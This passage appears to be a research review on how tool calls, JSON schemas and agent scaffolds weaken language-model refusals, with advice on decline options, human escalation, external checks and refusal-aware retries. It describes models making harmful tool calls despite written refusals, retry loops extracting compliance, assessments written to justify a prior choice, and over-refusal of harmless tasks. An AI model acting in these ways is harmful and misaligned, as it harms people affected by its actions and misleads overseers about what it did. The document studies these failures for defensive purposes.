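The agents that Takehi and colleagues tested refused less often than a model that answered directly, even though alternating between reasoning and tool calls gave them more opportunities to reconsider. The researchers suggest that tool results make the harmful request less prominent. Consistent with this, repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average.

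They also found more failures in runs with more calls, but this is weaker evidence, since a model that has already started helping will make more calls anyway. What the tool returns seems to matter little. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one, 34.2% against 34.0%.

Deliberation can also come too late to affect a tool call. Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of harmful calls, and they describe the refusal as following the call. A "concerns" field placed after the verdict has the same problem. The model might not have made the call if it had written the refusal first, but the experiment didn't vary the order.

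Training results give some support to the explanation that the unfamiliar format is responsible. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in any example. Harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and these models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. Refusals learned in prose can therefore carry over to tool calls. This transfer isn't reliable, however, because in the other four models the training also reduced legitimate tool use or produced broken output.

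The format of the call can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the image experiment wrote their final answers in ordinary prose and still refused less. Models also still recognise harm when tools are present. Rodríguez and colleagues found that a direction separating harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them with tools, with an AUC of 0.76–0.91. At the same harm reading, however, the models were less likely to refuse with tools, especially when the reading was low.

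A tendency to use whatever tools are available fits this evidence best. It would explain why models refuse less often when they can see a tool, why they usually refuse even less when told to call one, and why the system prompt matters so much in *Mind the GAP*. It is also compatible with gaps in safety training, since a model that has mostly learned to use tools helpfully has had little practice in not using them. The evidence doesn't rule out that lost deliberation also contributes, because none of these experiments compared the same tool-using agent with thinking on and off.

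They also let the model choose whether to call a tool. Forcing the call might have a larger effect on refusals. On Claude models, a forced call comes without a reasoning trace, and forced calls cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard maths to 10%.

Giving a model a separate way to decline can change its behaviour even when it can already refuse in prose. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a refusal tool and an explicit safety check they could run before acting. On AgentHarm's harmful tasks, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 0% to 92%, and its harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 to 0.07. It also began refusing 19% of harmless tasks. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 0% to 91%, but its harm score fell only from 0.11 to 0.06. GPT-5 had evidently been avoiding most of the harm without a recorded refusal, so the rise in its refusal rate overstates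 how much its behaviour improved. Because the agents received the check and the refusal tool together, we can't tell how much of the change came from extra deliberation and how much from a clearer way to decline.

### When a schema prevents the call

A required format can also stop a model from using tools at all. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a business system and reproduced it with six open models. The tasks, such as checking whether a company was legitimate, all required outside information. They take the term "constraint tax" from *The Constraint Tax*, which used it for lost accuracy, and apply it to lost actions.

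All six models called a tool in every run when they had tools and no required JSON schema, but never did when the developer also required a schema. Nearly all could still produce valid JSON. Each model had only five rounds per condition, but a change from 100% to 0% in all six is unlikely to be chance. Simpler schemas didn't restore tool calls, and neither did a setting that required one.

Constrained decoding was the cause, at least in the Qwen models. These models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket, but a JSON object has to open with a brace, so the mask blocks the call at its first token. Additional training didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept calling tools in every run with the schema, so tool calls and output schemas can work together.

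Some of the blocked models' outputs suggested that they would otherwise have used a tool. One output included a field stating that the model needed to search, and another labelled invented content "Simulated Web Search Results." Tool use returned to 100% when Li and colleagues let the models use tools first and applied the schema only to a second call for the final answer.

The experiment contained no harmful requests, but its result matters for how researchers measure safety. An agent whose schema blocks tool calls would make no forbidden calls, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only calls, even if the model hadn't declined anything. The schema would also block useful calls. In the personnel program, the model couldn't look up a medical certificate before deciding whether someone had lied. It also couldn't decline if the only recognised way to do so were a refusal tool.

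## Direct comparisons of free text and JSON

A direct test of whether JSON suppresses refusals would involve sending a model the same harmful requests twice, once asking for prose and once for JSON, and counting how often it declines in each format. No one appears to have published such a test on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. The closest studies deal with restaurant orders and with decisions about loans, hospital patients and grades. Both found that JSON did no harm, but neither measured refusals of harmful requests.

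### Enforcing a schema on restaurant orders

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested models that turn a customer's words into an order that restaurant software can carry out. The benchmark has 300 requests and a menu of seven items. Some orders are simple, while others shouldn't go ahead, such as "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles." The model fills in a JSON object with five fields, including its reasons and a status of "accepted," "needs_clarification" or "rejected_safety."

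Li gave every request to four open models under two conditions. In both, Li requested JSON and included the schema in the prompt, but the provider enforced the schema in only one. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of enforcement and can't show what the models would have done in free text.

An unsafe acceptance is an order that the model marks as accepted even though the restaurant shouldn't carry it out. The order might conflict with the customer's allergy or diet, or include something that isn't on the menu, such as pineapple on a burger.

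| Model | Unsafe acceptances, schema in the prompt only | Unsafe acceptances, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcement didn't raise the rate in any model. The drops of 5.0 points in Llama and 3.3 points in Gemma were statistically significant, and the other two were not.

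Most of the improvement had little to do with safety in the usual sense. Across the four models, unsafe acceptances fell by 28, from 221 to 193 out of 1,200, and 17 of that drop came from orders for items or toppings that the restaurant doesn't offer. Acceptances that outright conflicted with an allergy or diet fell only from 77 to 74 out of 240. Llama also chose the right status less often with enforcement (69.7%, against 74.3% without it), so it probably made more mistakes of other kinds, such as turning down acceptable orders.

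All of this is very different from refusing a harmful request. The model only has to notice that an order for satay noodles contradicts the customer's allergy, and the customer isn't asking for help with a crime. The schema also includes two ways to decline. Li's results suggest that enforcing a schema with good options for declining doesn't necessarily make a model more compliant. The personnel program, with its four employee codes, has no such option.

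### Free text and JSON in decisions that follow rules

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) compares free text with JSON, but it mainly tests whether emotional stories sway a model that has to apply strict rules. In one case, a lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the model should deny the loan however moving the applicant's story is. Chun and Elkins wrote nine such cases about loans, hospital triage and grade appeals, and found that the stories had almost no effect.

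They then considered whether JSON was protecting the models, since a form leaves little room for a model to talk itself into sympathy. This is the argument about formats and deliberation in reverse, because here the written reasoning would do the harm. To test it, they replaced the JSON requirement with an instruction to explain the reasoning and state a decision. The comparison covered 5,760 trials and eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. They calculated

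format effect = (E_text − N_text) − (E_JSON − N_JSON)

where E is the approval rate with an emotional story and N is the approval rate with a neutral passage of similar length. The emotional story changed approvals by −0.8 percentage points in free text and −0.5 in JSON. The reported format effect is −0.2 points, which differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.

This result doesn't rule out that JSON changes decisions. If JSON raised approvals by 20 points with both kinds of story, the increases would cancel and the formula would still give zero. Each shift also had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a format effect of a few points. And a denied loan isn't a refusal, because the model has done what the user asked.

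A separate test with DeepSeek R1 is more informative about deliberation because the model's reasoning traces are readable. The model had to answer in JSON, yet every trace that followed an emotional story mentioned the story and dismissed it as irrelevant before applying the rules. So a JSON requirement doesn't always stop a reasoning model from considering information that doesn't affect its answer. Chun and Elkins didn't collect traces for free-text answers, so we can't tell whether JSON made the reasoning shorter.

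They also tried removing two fields, one for the facts the models had used and one for the facts they had ignored. This made almost no difference. But the paper lists the decision as the first field, and if the models wrote the fields in that order, the other two came too late to influence the decision.

### Refusals that depend on the question

Even without JSON, how a researcher poses a question can greatly change how often a model refuses. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes that could matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations. Hung used five kinds of prompt, called "instruments" in the study, including one that asked for a choice between two outcomes and one that asked for an exchange rate between them.

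Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions, and no other model refused more than 1.3%. The exchange-rate prompt drew the most refusals, at 8.6% across all models. From these totals and the number of calls, we calculate that Claude refused 60–69% of the exchange-rate questions but only about 5–7% of the rest. A refusal rate measured with one kind of prompt would therefore be a very poor estimate of the rate with the other.

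None of the five prompts tested JSON, and they differed in both the question and the answer format. Claude may also have been declining to claim a preference rather than objecting to harm. The study still shows that a comparison between free text and JSON has to ask the same question in both formats, because a different question could also change how often the model refuses.

A more restrictive prompt can make models safer. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one fact that determined whether an action was safe, such as whether a policy allowed a file upload. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 53% of the unsafe actions when asked for a verdict, but chose the unsafe action 89% of the time when asked what to do next. All six models responded more strongly to the safety fact, by 8 to 29 percentage points, when the step was presented as a single decision instead of letting them carry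 on with the task. In every version, including the more restrictive ones, the models could decline by stopping.

### How scoring can create or hide an effect

Gringras traced a gap between multiple-choice and open-ended safety scores to the way each format was scored, and a comparison with JSON has the same weakness. Small details of a text search can change the results a great deal. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) looked for refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't." The original search missed 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Llama seemed to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans until those refusals were counted, which raised the ratio to 1.76.

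Their search also counted any text under 50 characters as a refusal. That rule is reasonable for the written explanations they applied it to, but it would fail badly on short JSON. For example, it would count the 15-character reply `{"employee": 3}` as a refusal when it is an accusation.

A model can also refuse inside a valid JSON object. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, the researchers removed figures that questions needed. In a small fraction of replies, some GPT-5 models returned an empty list of answers and explained that the figure was missing. The benchmark marks these replies as wrong, which makes sense for an exam, but the scores alone don't distinguish refusals from errors. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals from its main analysis, along with replies that its software can't read.

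Empty and partial replies cause the opposite problem, because they contain no refusal phrases to search for. The keyword search in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) counts every empty output as a non-refusal. An example response in Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* contains only the text "Hello.." and a stop reason of "refusal." OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field, so a scorer that reads only the JSON answer won't find them.

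Providers also record refusals differently. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as judges, warns that software that recognises only one provider's refusal marker would report a refusal rate of zero for every other provider. Blocks by a provider's classifier can make up a sizeable part of total refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier blocked 18.6% of a set of 97 harmful prompts sent to Claude Opus 5. These blocks could hide part of a change in the model's own refusals.

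An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A personnel program prompts a model 100 times to identify which employee is lying about sick days. The schema has a field for the employee and a text field for comments. One scorer searches the reply for "I can't" or "I cannot," and the other reads the whole response, including the stop reason.

| What the model returned | Replies | Refusals found by keyword search | Refusals found by reading everything |
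|---|---|---|---|
| JSON that names an employee | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| JSON that names an employee and adds "I cannot be certain" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| JSON with no employee and the comment "These records don't show who lied" | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| "I can't tell from these records," in prose | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No text, with the stop reason "refusal" | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| JSON that stops halfway at the token limit | 8 | 0 | 0 |
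| **Total** | **100** | **15** | **37** |

A keyword search of the 100 JSON replies gives a refusal rate of 15%, but counting every refusal gives 37%. If the model also refused 37% of the time in free text, always with "I can't," the keyword search would suggest that JSON had cut refusals by 22 points, even though the format had only changed where they appeared.

Other rules give different refusal rates. Discarding every reply that isn't valid JSON before searching leaves 70 replies, and the keyword search flags 5 of them (7%) as refusals. All five are false positives, because the model named an employee in each. Counting every reply that isn't valid JSON as a refusal gives a rate of 30%, but this includes eight replies that ran out of tokens and leaves out the 15 refusals in valid JSON.

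In Hung's data, Claude gave an unusable answer to 36.7% of the questions and Hermes, a model built on Llama, to 62.9%. Hermes refused only 1.3% of the time, and most of its other failures were malformed replies, so counting every unusable answer as a refusal would wrongly make Hermes look like the more reluctant model. Hung avoided this mistake by sorting replies into valid answers, deflections, hedges, refusals, malformed text and errors, and recording separately whether the token limit had cut each reply off.

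### Why a text field is unlike a forced letter

An instruction to answer with only a letter made Llama-3.1-8B much less likely to refuse. JSON with a text field is less restrictive because the model can still write a refusal in that field, or reason there if the field comes before the verdict.

Maths scores also differ between kinds of JSON, though they measure accuracy, not safety. On hard problems, GPT-4o got 51% right in JSON mode, where it could choose its own fields, and 40% with Fan's long, detailed schema.

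A JSON object that accepts only four employee codes is effectively a forced choice, so its effect on refusals should be much closer to that of a forced letter than to that of a JSON object with a comments field. The restaurant schema is in between because the model must pick a status from a list, but two of the three choices let it avoid accepting the order.

A text field could still make refusals less likely. Its name may suggest a particular kind of answer. For example, a field called "employee" suggests a person's name. Models may also have seen few refusals inside JSON during safety training, just as they may have seen few in code. Experiments that force the model to answer with a letter can't show how strong these effects are, because they give the model no text field.

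### The missing experiment

The closest study that used standard harmful requests varied their wording, not the output format. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used benchmarks. Each model received every request in its original wording and in four others, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation.

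Their results show why a JSON experiment would have to measure more than refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71% of the original requests and 59% of the Chinese ones. But its harmful answers also fell, from 15% to 8%, because more of its replies neither refused nor gave useful harmful help. A similar drop in refusals under JSON wouldn't by itself show that the model had become less safe.

Averages can also hide changes in both directions. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one other wording, even though the overall rates changed little. *JudgeSense* usefully measures this as the share of pairs in which the model refuses exactly one of the two versions. If JSON removed 30 refusals and added 30 others across 400 requests, the refusal rate would stay the same, but this share would be 60 ÷ 400, or 15%.

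The design that *Inference for Reasoning Models* used to separate the request for JSON from its enforcement would also work for refusals. With R as the refusal rate in each condition, the two effects would be

request effect = R_free − R_requested

enforcement effect = R_requested − R_enforced

If a model refused 80% of harmful requests in free text, 74% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 60% when a token mask enforced JSON, asking for JSON would account for 6 points of the drop in refusals and the mask for the other 14.

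To find out whether lost deliberation caused any drop in refusals, the researchers would also need to turn thinking on and off, and to include or omit a text field before the verdict. They would need the same decline option in every schema and a set of harmless requests as a control. If refusals fell by the same amount in every version, something else would have to be the cause, such as the request for JSON itself.

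The experiment would also need a baseline for chance variation. When Zhou and colleagues ran the original requests five times at the least random setting, no safe response became harmful in either model they checked. Responses vary more at the settings most applications use, so researchers would have to repeat the free-text condition to see how many refusals change when the format stays the same.

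A keyword search wouldn't be good enough for scoring the replies. The one Zhou and colleagues tried labelled fewer than 1% of replies as unsafe, while their judge model found average rates of 8–13%. But a judge model's verdict can depend on how its instructions are worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts that all use the same definition of harm. Scoring the free-text and JSON replies with several such prompts would show whether a difference between the formats depends on the wording.

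## Designing agent scaffolds that keep room for deliberation

An agent works in steps. At each one the model picks an action, and the scaffold carries it out. Suppose the manager asks the personnel program's agent to deal with whoever is faking sick days, and every step has to look like this:

```json
{"action": "issue_warning", "arguments": {"employee": 3}}
```

The schema allows two actions, reading an employee's records and issuing a warning, and the only argument is an employee code from 1 to 4. With thinking turned off, the model has no place in its output to reason about the request. It also has no valid way to decline, since reading the records again only delays the warning. A developer can revise this step in four stages.

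| Change | In the personnel program | Explanation of lost refusals it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the action | A text field called "assessment" ahead of "action" | The format leaves no room to deliberate |
| A decline option | A third action, "decline" | The format gives the model no way to refuse |
| A route to a human | A fourth action, "ask_human" | The pull towards a valid answer leads the model to guess |
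| A check outside the model | Software that blocks warnings without written approval | None: it limits the harm when the model fails to refuse |

### Reasoning before the action

The "assessment" field has to come before "action" to influence it. Developers can also let the model deliberate before it acts by turning thinking on, or by letting it answer in free text and using a second call to fill in the schema. On maths problems, letting the model reason before formatting its answer recovered most of the accuracy lost to format constraints. The evidence that this also recovers refusals is much weaker, and in forced-choice tests thinking barely protected Qwen3-8B.

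In March 2025, Anthropic introduced a "think" tool that lets Claude stop and reason partway through a task. According to Willison (2025), *The "think" tool*, its only input is a thought, which it adds to a log without fetching information or changing anything else. The tool was meant for reasoning about the results of earlier tool calls, which aren't available yet when a model reasons before starting its reply.

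Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow a company's policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 37% of the airline tasks without the tool and 57% with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about the policy. Without those examples, the gain was much smaller, about the same as from extended thinking. Much of the improvement therefore came from showing the model what to think about. In the retail tasks, which have a simpler policy, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%, and on a software engineering benchmark it added 1.6%. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the tool in most cases.

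These tasks measure rule-following, which is closer to refusal than maths is, but they don't measure refusals of harmful requests. Agents can also reason about the wrong subject between tool calls. The agents that Takehi and colleagues tested reasoned between calls and still refused less often than models without tools. When they refused, 52% of their final answers opened by describing the image and only 10% opened with a safety concern, compared with 26% without tools. Prompt layout explained little of the drop in refusals. In five proprietary models, a more structured prompt changed the failure rate by at most 0.5 points, while access to tools raised it by about 4.

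Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence on what the reasoning should cover. Their agents write a plan, may add a safety check, and then call a tool, answer or use a refusal tool. The check considers possible harm, permission changes and irreversible effects. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the check, and gave both versions the refusal tool. The original model refused 74% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks. That rate fell to 59% in the version that only planned and rose to 87% in the version with the check.

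This comparison covers one small model, and results from another model in the study complicate it. After the full training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the safety check on 0.1% of turns but refused 89% of harmful tasks, up from 86%. A model that already reasons at length may not need a separate field. For a model that doesn't reason at length, the "assessment" field should probably require specific answers, such as what the records prove and what happens to the employee if the model is wrong.

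The reasoning may also work better before the model sees any tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found that much of the drop in refusals occurs as soon as a tool is visible. A scaffold could therefore request the assessment in a first call without tools, although their study didn't test this design.

### A decline option

The next change adds a "decline" action with a text argument for the reason. Chen and colleagues tested the forced-choice equivalent. They added a fifth option, "I refuse to answer," to the version of their English questions that gives four harmful options and asks for a choice and an explanation.

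| Model | Harmful compliance, four options | With the refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The option worked very well in five models but failed in Llama, which chose it only 2% of the time. Llama refused in its own words in another 33% of cases, about as often as it had avoided harmful answers before the change.

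Chen and colleagues also tried a safety preamble (a system prompt that emphasises safety) without changing the four harmful options. They tested it only on GPT-4o, where harmful compliance again fell from 34.3% to 1.3%. None of the options let GPT-4o decline, so it must have refused by departing from the format. This result is at least as consistent with a competing pull towards a valid answer as with the lack of a decline option. Under constrained decoding, however, the model can't depart from the format, so a preamble alone couldn't produce a refusal.

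The third remedy addresses gaps in safety training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the model that had ignored the refusal option, on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones paired with ordinary answers. On 60 new harmful questions, harmful compliance fell from 65.0% to 0.0%. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. A first attempt, which used only the harmful questions, had taught the model to refuse the multiple-choice format itself, even when the questions were harmless.

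The pilot is strong evidence that training can close the gap in this one format, but it is small. With zero failures in 60 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. The new questions also had the same layout as the training questions, so the pilot can't show whether the model would decline in JSON or in a tool call. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the refusal option or the preamble affected harmless questions, and they didn't try any of the three remedies on the model-written questions that Claude Sonnet 4 had failed on.

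### A route to a human

Declining doesn't help the manager much if a medical certificate could settle the matter. A fourth action, "ask_human," lets the agent stop and ask a person a question. Chen and colleagues recommend such an option alongside refusal, but they didn't test one.

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their bitcoin to the address in a saved note, but the note contains two addresses.

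The standard prompt already let an agent end a task by giving a final answer. A second prompt told the agent it could quit at any time. A third listed situations in which the agent must quit, such as when it needed more information to act safely. A judge model scored each run's safety from 0 to 3.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told it can quit | Told when to quit | Tasks quit under the third prompt |
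|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |

Across all twelve model settings, mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average, and explaining when to use it raised safety by 0.40. In the paper's bitcoin example, the agent told only that it can quit notices the two addresses and sends the money anyway, while the agent given a list of situations for quitting stops and asks which address is right. A developer who adds "ask_human" to a schema should therefore also describe in the prompt when to use it. Some models still won't use it; Llama-3.1-8B never quit under the third prompt and had also ignored the fifth option in the forced-choice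 test.

Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's safety score by 0.17 points under the standard prompt and by 0.27 under the strictest one. As a rough comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 gained much more, 1.2 points, from the instructions.

Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average, but that average understates the loss for the models that gained the most safety. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10, and GPT-4o lost 0.31. Every task in the benchmark was also built to go wrong easily, so the scores don't measure how often these agents would stop during routine work. They also don't show what an agent does with an answer, because quitting ended the run.

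In the personnel program, the question should go to someone other than the manager, who has already asked for action and would probably approve it. With all three changes, the step might look like this:

```json
{
  "assessment": "The dates show absences, not false claims of illness.",
  "action": "ask_human",
  "arguments": {"question": "Is there any evidence besides the dates?"}
}
```

### A check outside the model

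The last change adds a check by ordinary software, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Before the scaffold issues a warning, the software looks for a signed approval from the personnel department and blocks the call if there isn't one. Restaurant software could check an order against the customer's allergies in the same way. Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in the experiments by Cartagena and Teixeira.

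The scaffold has to check tool calls directly, because a model can refuse in its text and still make a harmful call. For this reason, Nawal and colleagues warn against using text refusals as a proxy for what a model does with its tools. If the text and the call don't match, the scaffold should hold the call until a person has looked at it.

A check like this can enforce only written rules. It can confirm that an approval exists, but it can't judge whether four absence records justify a warning. Rules work best for actions with serious consequences and clear conditions. The model or a person still has to judge the unclear cases.

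### Retrying until the output parses

A scaffold can cancel the benefit of these changes by treating refusals as errors. Many programs try again when a reply doesn't parse, and OpenAI suggests retries as a possible safeguard in JSON mode. Suppose the personnel program accepts only an employee code. On each try, the model refuses in prose with probability r and otherwise returns a code. If the tries are independent, the probability that all n of them are refusals is

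P(all refuse) = rⁿ

With r = 0.8, the refusals soon run out.

| Tries allowed | All tries refuse | The program gets an employee code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% |

So a model that refuses four times out of five ends up accusing someone in two-thirds of cases. If the program stores only replies that parse, its records will contain the accusations but none of the refusals.

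Real tries are not fully independent. Suppose the model refuses half of the requests every time and the other half 60% of the time. The average refusal rate is still 80%, but the model refuses all five tries in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ = 54% of cases, rather than the 33% expected if tries were independent.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured something similar in seven open models. They took prompts that a model refused when the software always picked the most likely token, and sampled ten replies to each at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. On average, 92% of single replies were still refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was a coherent answer. If every reply had the same 8% chance of not being a refusal, about 57% of prompts would get at least one non-refusal.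 Refusals therefore seem to cluster on certain prompts, although incoherent replies account for part of the gap. Few applications use such a high temperature, and some of the refused prompts were harmless.

Retries can also be worse than the formula predicts. Some programs add an error message such as "Return only valid JSON" before the next try. An instruction to answer with only a letter sharply reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, so this kind of error message could lower r with each attempt.

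The remedy is to treat a refusal as a valid result. OpenAI's sample code does this by checking for a cut-off reply, a refusal or a content-filter stop before parsing anything. A scaffold should retry only when the output is truncated or malformed, and pass a prose refusal to the user or a reviewer. A "decline" action makes refusals easier to handle because it parses like any other action.

Howard and colleagues built a method for preserving refusals at high sampling temperatures. Their software first generates the start of the most likely reply. If that text matches a known refusal opening, the software lets the model finish and returns the reply. If not, it discards the text and samples as usual. The method preserved 98.3% of refusals and added 2–4% to the typical delay for other requests. Because it relies on opening phrases, it would need adapting to recognise a "decline" action in JSON.

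### Sub-calls that lose part of the question

Some scaffolds spread a single request over several calls to the model. In the October 2026 version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras compared three such scaffolds with direct use of the model, using 60,112 scored answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A ReAct agent alternates between written thoughts and tool calls. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy can then revise once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each in a separate call and then combines the results.

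| Scaffold | Answers scored as safe | Change from direct use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

The study uses "safe" in an unusual sense, with benchmarks that test for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and over-refusal. Only 125 of the 2,617 items are requests that a model should refuse, so the study is weak evidence about how models handle harmful requests. The ReAct result also involves less agent behaviour than the name implies, because the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with detailed logs.

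Map-reduce did badly largely because the sub-calls didn't receive the whole question. Gringras followed 150 questions through the scaffold and found answer options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in at most 5 of the inputs to any later sub-call. The right choice on many of the bias questions is "unknown," the equivalent of a decline option, so most sub-calls never received that option. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased answers to these questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. When Gringras put the options back into every sub-call, four of five models recovered 40–91% of their losses, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none.

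A lack of reasoning doesn't explain the drop. On 200 of the items, Gringras had five models reason at length without splitting the question, and their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered the same models' scores on those items by 5.5 to 30 points. In the personnel program, a sub-call might receive only "How many Mondays did employee 3 miss?" The model would have room to deliberate, but the question wouldn't show that the answer could lead to a warning. Each sub-call needs the original request and the decline option as well as its own part of the task.

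The way Gringras posed and scored the questions affected the scores more than ReAct or the critic did. On matched items, open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher than multiple-choice answers for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. The scoring methods also differed, so these gaps don't show that the models became safer. Gringras counts unreadable answers as unsafe, and under that rule map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 14.7 points. Excluding those answers reduces the drop to 10.7 points.

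The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its tool calls. Developers therefore have to test a model in the scaffold they will deploy it in.

### What the changes cost

Written reasoning takes tokens and time. Suppose an action alone takes 20 tokens, a written assessment adds 150, and the model generates 100 tokens a second. Each step then takes 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2, and a task of 20 steps takes 34 seconds instead of 4. Developers pay for hidden reasoning too. Anthropic charges for the full trace even when the response contains only a summary.

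The increase in output length can be modest. After training by Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's output grew by about half, from roughly 120 tokens a turn to 185. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's output shrank from about 1,170 tokens to 260 on harmless tasks, because the training also penalised long turns. A model can also use fewer tokens by writing the safety check only when a step seems risky, and Phi-4 wrote one on 30.5% of turns. Similarly, Anthropic found no benefit from the think tool when a task needed only one tool call or had few rules.

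A more cautious agent may also refuse work it should do. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5 the safety check and the refusal tool, its refusals of harmless tasks rose from 0% to 24%. This isn't inevitable, since training reduced Phi-4's refusals of harmless tasks from 43% to 19%, though its refusals of harmful tasks also fell from 94% to 88%.

The wording of a safety check can matter more than the extra call. In the multi-agent scaffold that Gringras tested, the critic was told to look for bias, among other faults. Under this scaffold, accuracy on bias questions whose answer was in the passage fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how forcefully the prompts warned about bias. The mildest version changed overall accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points in every model. With the most forceful version, models answered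 "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions that the passage answered, compared with 9.4% in direct use. But a similarly forceful warning about misconceptions raised truthfulness scores in all six models.

A model can write its assessment only to justify a choice it has already made, and this is the hardest problem to notice. It can happen even when the assessment field comes before the action, since Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal before a model had written any reasoning. A field called "reason_for_warning" makes it more likely, because the name implies that a warning is needed. A well-written justification could then make a reviewer in the personnel department more willing to approve a bad decision.

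A developer who can supply the start of the model's output can test whether the assessment field influences the decision by editing the assessment and letting the model continue. One version concludes that the dates prove nothing, and another concludes that employee 3 lied. If the model issues the warning in both cases, the field isn't influencing the decision, and the extra tokens produce only an explanation.
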